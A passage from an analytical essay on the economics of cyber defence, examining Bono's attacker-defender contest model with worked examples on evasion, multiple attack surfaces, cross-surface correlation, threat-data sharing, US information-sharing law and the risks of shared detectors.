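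Published evasion experiments give a rough idea of the curve's shape, which differs from the one Bono assumes. If the share of detections that survived the import attack by Dautartas and colleagues stands in for δ, then 1/δ rises from 1 with no added imports to 1.2 with five, 2.9 with 20 and 17.5 with 50. The rise accelerates, which violates the condition for uniqueness, though a contest that violates it may still have only one equilibrium. The comparison is also loose because the number of imports is a poor measure of what the attacker spent, most of which probably went into working out which imports to add. Still, these are the only measured numbers in the comparison, and they look more like the erosion that Bono excludes.

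A proper estimate needs breach rates at several levels of both the defender's investment in detection and the attacker's investment in evasion. An organisation could hire testers, give some more time to prepare than others, and have them attack copies of a system with and without the detector. Suppose their success rates matched those in the example.

| | No detector | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Testers with no preparation | 20.0% | 5.9% |
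| Testers with preparation | 27.3% | 15.8% |

Without the detector, preparation multiplies the odds of a breach by 1.5, which gives h. The detector divides the odds by four against unprepared testers and by two against prepared ones. Subtracting the 1 in the formula leaves 3 and 1, so the defence keeps a third of its effectiveness against prepared testers. Repeating this with other amounts of preparation would trace out the curve, and varying the defence budget would test whether the contest function is right. Even an 80% chance of distinguishing 5.9% from 15.8% at the usual level of significance would require about 150 attempts in each of those two cells.

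Randomised trials of detection tools already exist. In Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, security analysts sorted emails that users had reported as phishing, and some of the analysts had help from a Microsoft AI agent. Those analysts found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Such a trial measures the tool's benefit against one set of emails. To measure how evasion erodes that benefit, researchers would have to repeat the trial with emails that testers had spent varying amounts of time rewriting to mislead the agent.

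They would also need to do this as an experiment, because ordinary records would be misleading. Organisations that expect more attacks spend more on defence, and attackers put more effort into richer targets, so heavy spending and frequent breaches can occur together even when the spending works. Jia and colleagues list this problem, which economists call endogeneity, among the main obstacles to estimating contest functions.

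Bono is an economist in Microsoft's Security division and works on the market for security products, according to Microsoft's staff profile *James Bono*. Microsoft therefore has a commercial interest in how much organisations spend on defence, though readers can check the algebra in Bono's paper. No reply to the paper seems to have been published by early December 2026. Majumdar and Chavan, writing in October on a closely related problem, discuss the work of Gordon and Loeb and of Ebel and Mitra but don't mention Bono's paper.

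## Defending many points of attack and sharing threat data

The model so far covers a single attack surface, meaning one point where someone can attack a system. Most organisations have many, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, and an intruder may need to breach only one. Bono extends the model to N surfaces. The outcome then depends heavily on whether evidence from one surface helps the defender detect attacks on another.

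### Dilution and correlation

Adding a surface doesn't reduce the records that the other surfaces produce, but the firm has to analyse the new ones. Let s be the firm's capacity to turn records into useful evidence. Bono assigns each of N identical surfaces a capacity of s/N^ρ, where ρ measures signal dilution. At ρ = 1, the surfaces split a fixed capacity equally, as when the same few analysts cover everything. At ρ = 0, every surface gets the full s. Automated analysis comes close to this if covering another surface takes almost no extra resources.

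Cross-correlation, γ, is the degree to which evidence on one surface helps detection on another. Suppose an employee opens an attachment, an unfamiliar laptop logs in to the employee's account, and the account then downloads thousands of files. Each event might be too ordinary to raise an alarm, but a detector that links all three could catch the intruder. The effective evidence on each surface is its own share plus γ times the shares of all the others:

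$$s_e = \frac{s}{N^{\rho}}\,\bigl[1+\gamma(N-1)\bigr]$$

With this in place of s, the arms race ratio before either side has invested is

$$R_0 = \frac{\alpha N^{\rho}}{\delta_0\, s\,\bigl[1+\gamma(N-1)\bigr]}$$

Here α is the rate at which the attacker's first investment strengthens attacks, and δ₀ is the effectiveness of a unit of defence before any erosion. In the earlier single-surface example, α = 0.5 and δ₀s = 1, so the ratio was 0.5. The table shows the ratio for ten surfaces.

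| Cross-correlation | Full dilution (ρ = 1) | Partial dilution (ρ = 0.5) | No dilution (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

With full dilution and no correlation, a unit of attack has five times the effect of a unit of defence. Full correlation brings this ratio back to 0.5, however many surfaces there are. A correlation of 0.5 is enough to keep the ratio below 1 for any number of surfaces. At a correlation of 0.1, the ratio passes 1 with the third surface and approaches 5 as more are added.

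Automating the analysis, which lowers ρ, can partly replace correlation. The bottom right of the table looks too optimistic because it implies that ten surfaces make defence ten times as effective as one. The formula adds up evidence from different surfaces as if it never overlapped, but ten records of the same stolen password are not ten times as informative as one.

### More surfaces still mean more ways in

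Bono concludes that full correlation completely neutralises the attacker's advantage from extra surfaces, which is true of the ratio but not of the chance of a breach. For the next table, suppose the firm invests 3, the attacker invests nothing and tries every surface, and each surface starts with a 20% breach probability. Suppose also that dilution is full and, as Bono assumes, that the attempts are independent.

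| | Breach probability on each surface | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| One surface | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Ten surfaces, correlation of 1 | 5.9% | 45% |
| Ten surfaces, correlation of 0.5 | 8.6% | 59% |
| Ten surfaces, no correlation | 16.1% | 83% |
| Ten surfaces, no investment | 20.0% | 89% |

Correlation is still very valuable, because without it the firm would need to invest 16.5 instead of 3 to reduce the chance of a breach to 59%. But even with full correlation, closing five of the ten surfaces would lower the chance of a breach from 45% to 26%, while the ratio would stay at 0.5. This fits the earlier evidence that reducing the attack surface was the most effective of the measures researchers had compared.

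Surfaces also differ in value. Loiseau presents a game by Chen and Leneutre in which an attacker divides limited resources among targets of different value. The attacker ignores the least valuable targets even when nobody monitors them, so the defender needn't monitor them either. If only four of the firm's ten surfaces were worth attacking, the ratio without correlation would be 2 instead of 5. Bono notes that attackers also look for the weakest surface, which could reduce this saving.

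Correlation doesn't protect a defence from erosion. If the defender invests 3 and the attacker invests 2, the ratio for ten surfaces is 3.75 without correlation and 1.5 with full correlation. The attacker's return from eroding the defence contributes 1 to both figures. Bono also treats correlation as given and leaves out its cost, so a firm can't use the model to work out how much to pay to connect its systems.

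### When attackers retreat to simpler attacks

A campaign that crosses several surfaces leaves more evidence to connect. Bono argues that good correlation therefore pushes attackers back to simple attacks on one surface, which are less powerful but leave little to correlate. The argument gives a critical level of correlation above which the simple attack pays better, provided that five conditions hold:

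- The campaign spans at least two surfaces and leaves traces that the defender can link.
- The defender's ability to correlate doesn't depend on which attack the attacker chooses.
- Correlation doesn't help against the simple attack.
- The campaign's extra profit over the simple attack falls continuously as correlation rises.
- That extra profit is positive without correlation and negative once the defender can link everything the campaign leaves behind.

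The result follows mainly from the last two conditions, because a quantity that falls continuously from positive to negative must equal zero at some point. Whether those conditions hold depends on the costs.

Suppose a breach is worth 100 to the attacker, the firm has invested 3, dilution is full and nobody erodes the defence. A simple attack succeeds 5.9% of the time. A campaign on three surfaces, with attacks 1.5 times as strong, succeeds 40% of the time without correlation and 24% with full correlation. Before its extra cost, the campaign earns 34 more than the simple attack without correlation and 18 more with full correlation. If the campaign costs an extra 25, attackers switch to the simple attack once correlation passes 0.43, and the chance of a breach drops from 31% to 5.9%. If it costs an extra 10, the campaign is more profitable at every level of correlation.

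With full dilution, correlation can at best protect each surface as well as if it were the only one. A stronger attack on more surfaces then always succeeds more often than the simple attack, so only its extra cost can make attackers retreat. Automation weakens this deterrent by making complex campaigns cheaper.

Higher stakes can also remove an attacker's reason to switch to simpler methods. If a breach in the example were worth 1,000 to the attacker, the campaign would earn 177 more than the simple attack even with full correlation, about seven times its extra cost of 25. Bono, however, expects attackers with a great deal to gain, such as states, to respond to good correlation by using simpler methods without giving up the target.

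Bono acknowledges that correlation also can't stop an attack that arrives through a compromised supplier. It can only help the firm detect what the intruder does next.

### Pushing attackers onto other firms

When attackers choose among firms, one firm's defence can divert attacks to another. Suppose one attacker picks the easier of two identical firms, or chooses at random if they are equally easy. An attack has a 20% chance of succeeding, and a breach costs the firm 100. Each firm has a 50% chance of being attacked, so it expects to lose 10. A defence that costs 6 would lower an attack's chance of success to 11.1%.

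| | Cost to firm A | Cost to firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither buys the defence | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only A buys it | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Both buy it | 11.6 | 11.6 | 23.1 |

Each firm does better by buying, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had bought. At a price of 4 instead of 6, both would come out slightly ahead, so competition to avoid being the easier target doesn't always lead to overspending. This competition also matters less if attackers can easily attack everyone at once. The earlier study of the cybercrime treaty offers some evidence that attackers do move to easier targets.

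Economists have found reasons why firms might spend too little or too much on security. *Externalities and the magnitude of cyber security underinvestment by private sector firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) reaches the standard result, that firms spend too little, for breaches that spread from one firm to another. A firm that protects itself also protects others, but it doesn't count their savings when it sets its budget. *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) shows that this result can reverse when attackers choose their targets.

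Loiseau cites work by Jiang, Anantharam and Walrand on how costly this neglect can be. Suppose there are ten firms, and each firm's spending protects each of the others half as well as their own spending does. If every firm considers only itself, the firms' total cost can be up to 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 times the lowest possible total. Bono's formula contains the same expression, but counts surfaces instead of firms.

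### Threat data as a public good

A firm can link events across its own systems, but without data from other firms, it can't see that the same intruder tried to break into 50 of them last week. Bono argues that firms will share too little of this data because each bears the full cost of sharing and gets only a small part of the benefit.

Suppose preparing a report on an attack costs a firm 1,000 dollars and the report saves each of 99 other firms 50 dollars. The report is worth 4,950 dollars in total to those firms and nothing to the firm that prepared it, which already knows about the attack. If all 100 firms prepared one report each, every firm would gain 3,950 dollars, but any one of them could save 1,000 dollars by reading the others' reports without preparing its own.

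Bono therefore expects firms to spend too much on private defence and too little on shared detection, but argues for this rather than deriving it from a model with many defenders. Overspending requires attackers who choose among targets, whereas firms can share too little even if attackers pick targets at random. Bono thinks large security platforms that collect data from many customers are important to solving the problem. Microsoft, Bono's employer, sells such a platform.

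### How little threat-data feeds overlap

Much of the threat data that firms exchange consists of indicators, such as the internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that an attacker has used. Companies also sell this data. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared two leading commercial providers in a market where providers charged roughly 100,000 to 650,000 dollars a year. For 22 groups of attackers that both providers tracked, the average overlap was 2.5% for file fingerprints, 2.8% for internet addresses and 4.0% for domain names. When both listed the same indicator, one listed it on average more than a month after the other.

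Over five months, 13% of the first provider's indicators also appeared in the second's feed, while 1.3% of the second's appeared in the first's. If each feed were a random sample of all relevant indicators, the second provider would have found about 13% of them and the first about 1.3%, for a combined total of about 14%. Real feeds are not random samples, since providers look in different places, but the estimate suggests that even a buyer of both would have missed many indicators.

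More recent measurements also show large differences:

- *BotScan* (2026) identified 183 active servers that control networks of hijacked devices. At least one scanner on VirusTotal flagged 144 of them, and the URLhaus blocklist contained 132. IBM X-Force flagged 30 and rated the other 153 harmless.
- *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) checked a week of network traffic against three lists of malicious domains. The lists matched 27, 236 and 2,907 names, and the two shorter sets of matches had no names in common.
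- *TIBlender* (2026) collected indicators from social media and found that between 83.0% and 99.6% of them were absent from each of six public feeds.

Low overlap means pooling could add a lot of information, but that information would not necessarily stop attacks. An attacker can change internet addresses far more easily than methods. Jin, Kim and colleagues examined about 6 million shared records from ten public sources in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* and found that only 0.09% of the indicators came with rules for detecting attacks. About 72% of malicious web addresses appeared in these sources at least as early as on VirusTotal, but malware signatures took much longer to appear.

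Sharing has the clearest value when a threat is new. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) followed a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing sources already listed 58.4% of the domains on the group's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The group's strict criteria for accepting domains kept false alarms low but excluded many of its members' own discoveries.

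*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for public data, with two types of source covering 92.6% of 54 attacks on critical infrastructure. However, the study included only attacks that had left some public sign by the day they happened, and it counted an attack as covered even if the source reported it only afterwards. High coverage of attacks can also coexist with low overlap between feeds, because different feeds may list different indicators for the same attack.

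None of these studies measures γ, which depends on how much the evidence improves detection rather than how much evidence firms exchange. *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* (2026) calls existing sharing passive and retrospective. It proposes combining live records from several sectors and isolating affected machines in under two seconds. This approach is closer to what Bono's model assumes.

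### Why firms hold back

Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, cite a finding that 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared what they learned. They also surveyed 18 people at five organisations who routinely prepare threat data for sharing, work that was mostly manual. Seventeen said the risk of exposing sensitive information was a challenge, and 13 said the same of separating signs of an attack from ordinary activity.

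AI may reduce that work. Vasan and colleagues tested three recent language models, which removed nearly every detail identifying the victim when told to put privacy first. But the models found only a fraction of the indicators in the raw evidence and couldn't judge which details the recipients needed, so an analyst still had to review the results.

Receiving data also takes time. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues interviewed customers of commercial feeds, who cared less about missed threats than about how much of their analysts' time a feed used. Each additional feed takes up some of the limited attention that ρ describes, so sharing more data can worsen dilution unless software does most of the sorting.

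Commercial interests also limit sharing. Providers forbid customers to share the data they buy, and vet customers partly to keep attackers from learning that they have been detected. Requiring firms to share may not help much. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models competing firms that each know something about risky customers. If a mandate doesn't compensate them for the cost of reporting truthfully, it can be little better than no sharing. The paper extends this reasoning to cybersecurity without testing it there.

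In the US, legal protection for sharing threat data is uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a threat with the government or each other. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long-term renewal that doesn't limit government pressure over online speech.

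Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. A House bill introduced on 8 December would renew the law again as part of a measure to fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

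The head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat data, told Roll Call that the uncertainty had not changed sharing much, although it might have discouraged new organisations from joining in. This suggests that legal protection is not the main constraint on firms that already share, but one organisation's impression is limited evidence.

### One detector for everyone

The main objection to shared detection is that if everyone relies on the same detector, an attacker who evades it once can evade it everywhere. In the earlier example, an evasion method cost 20,000 dollars to develop and earned 420 dollars more per attack than a plain attack, until a failure exposed it. The next table extends the example to 100 firms.

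| Firms and their detectors | Attacks before the method stops working | Attacker's profit in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 50 | 1,000 |
| 100 firms with the same detector and no sharing | 5,000 | 2,080,000 |
| 100 firms with the same detector and immediate sharing | 50 | 1,000 |
| 100 firms with the same detector, and sharing that allows 500 more attacks | 550 | 211,000 |

Identical detectors are therefore most dangerous when firms don't share what they discover. If one firm's discovery immediately updated every copy, the attacker would earn no more from 100 firms than from one. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues quote a director at the security company CrowdStrike who claims that an attacker detected on one machine has to scrap all of their "offensive infrastructure". That may sometimes be true among one company's customers, but the month-long delays between providers suggest that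 it often isn't across the market.

A shared detector may also be harder to evade because it learns from more attacks. In the last row of the table, the cost of developing the method would have to rise from 20,000 to 230,000 dollars to bring the attacker's profit back down to 1,000 dollars. With faster updates, a smaller increase would be enough.

Pooling data also creates risks. An attacker who joins the group can learn which methods its members have detected, or submit false data that makes every member's detector worse. Vetting members and checking submissions reduce these risks, but the volunteer group's experience shows that strict checks can discard new and useful information.

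Firms that share threat data can still use different detectors. This helps most when the detectors rely on different evidence, because attacks often transfer between similar models. Suppose all 100 firms use the same file scanner and 50 of them also monitor how programs behave. The monitors may catch malware that the scanner misses, and sharing those discoveries can protect the other 50 firms if the warning reaches them before the malware does.
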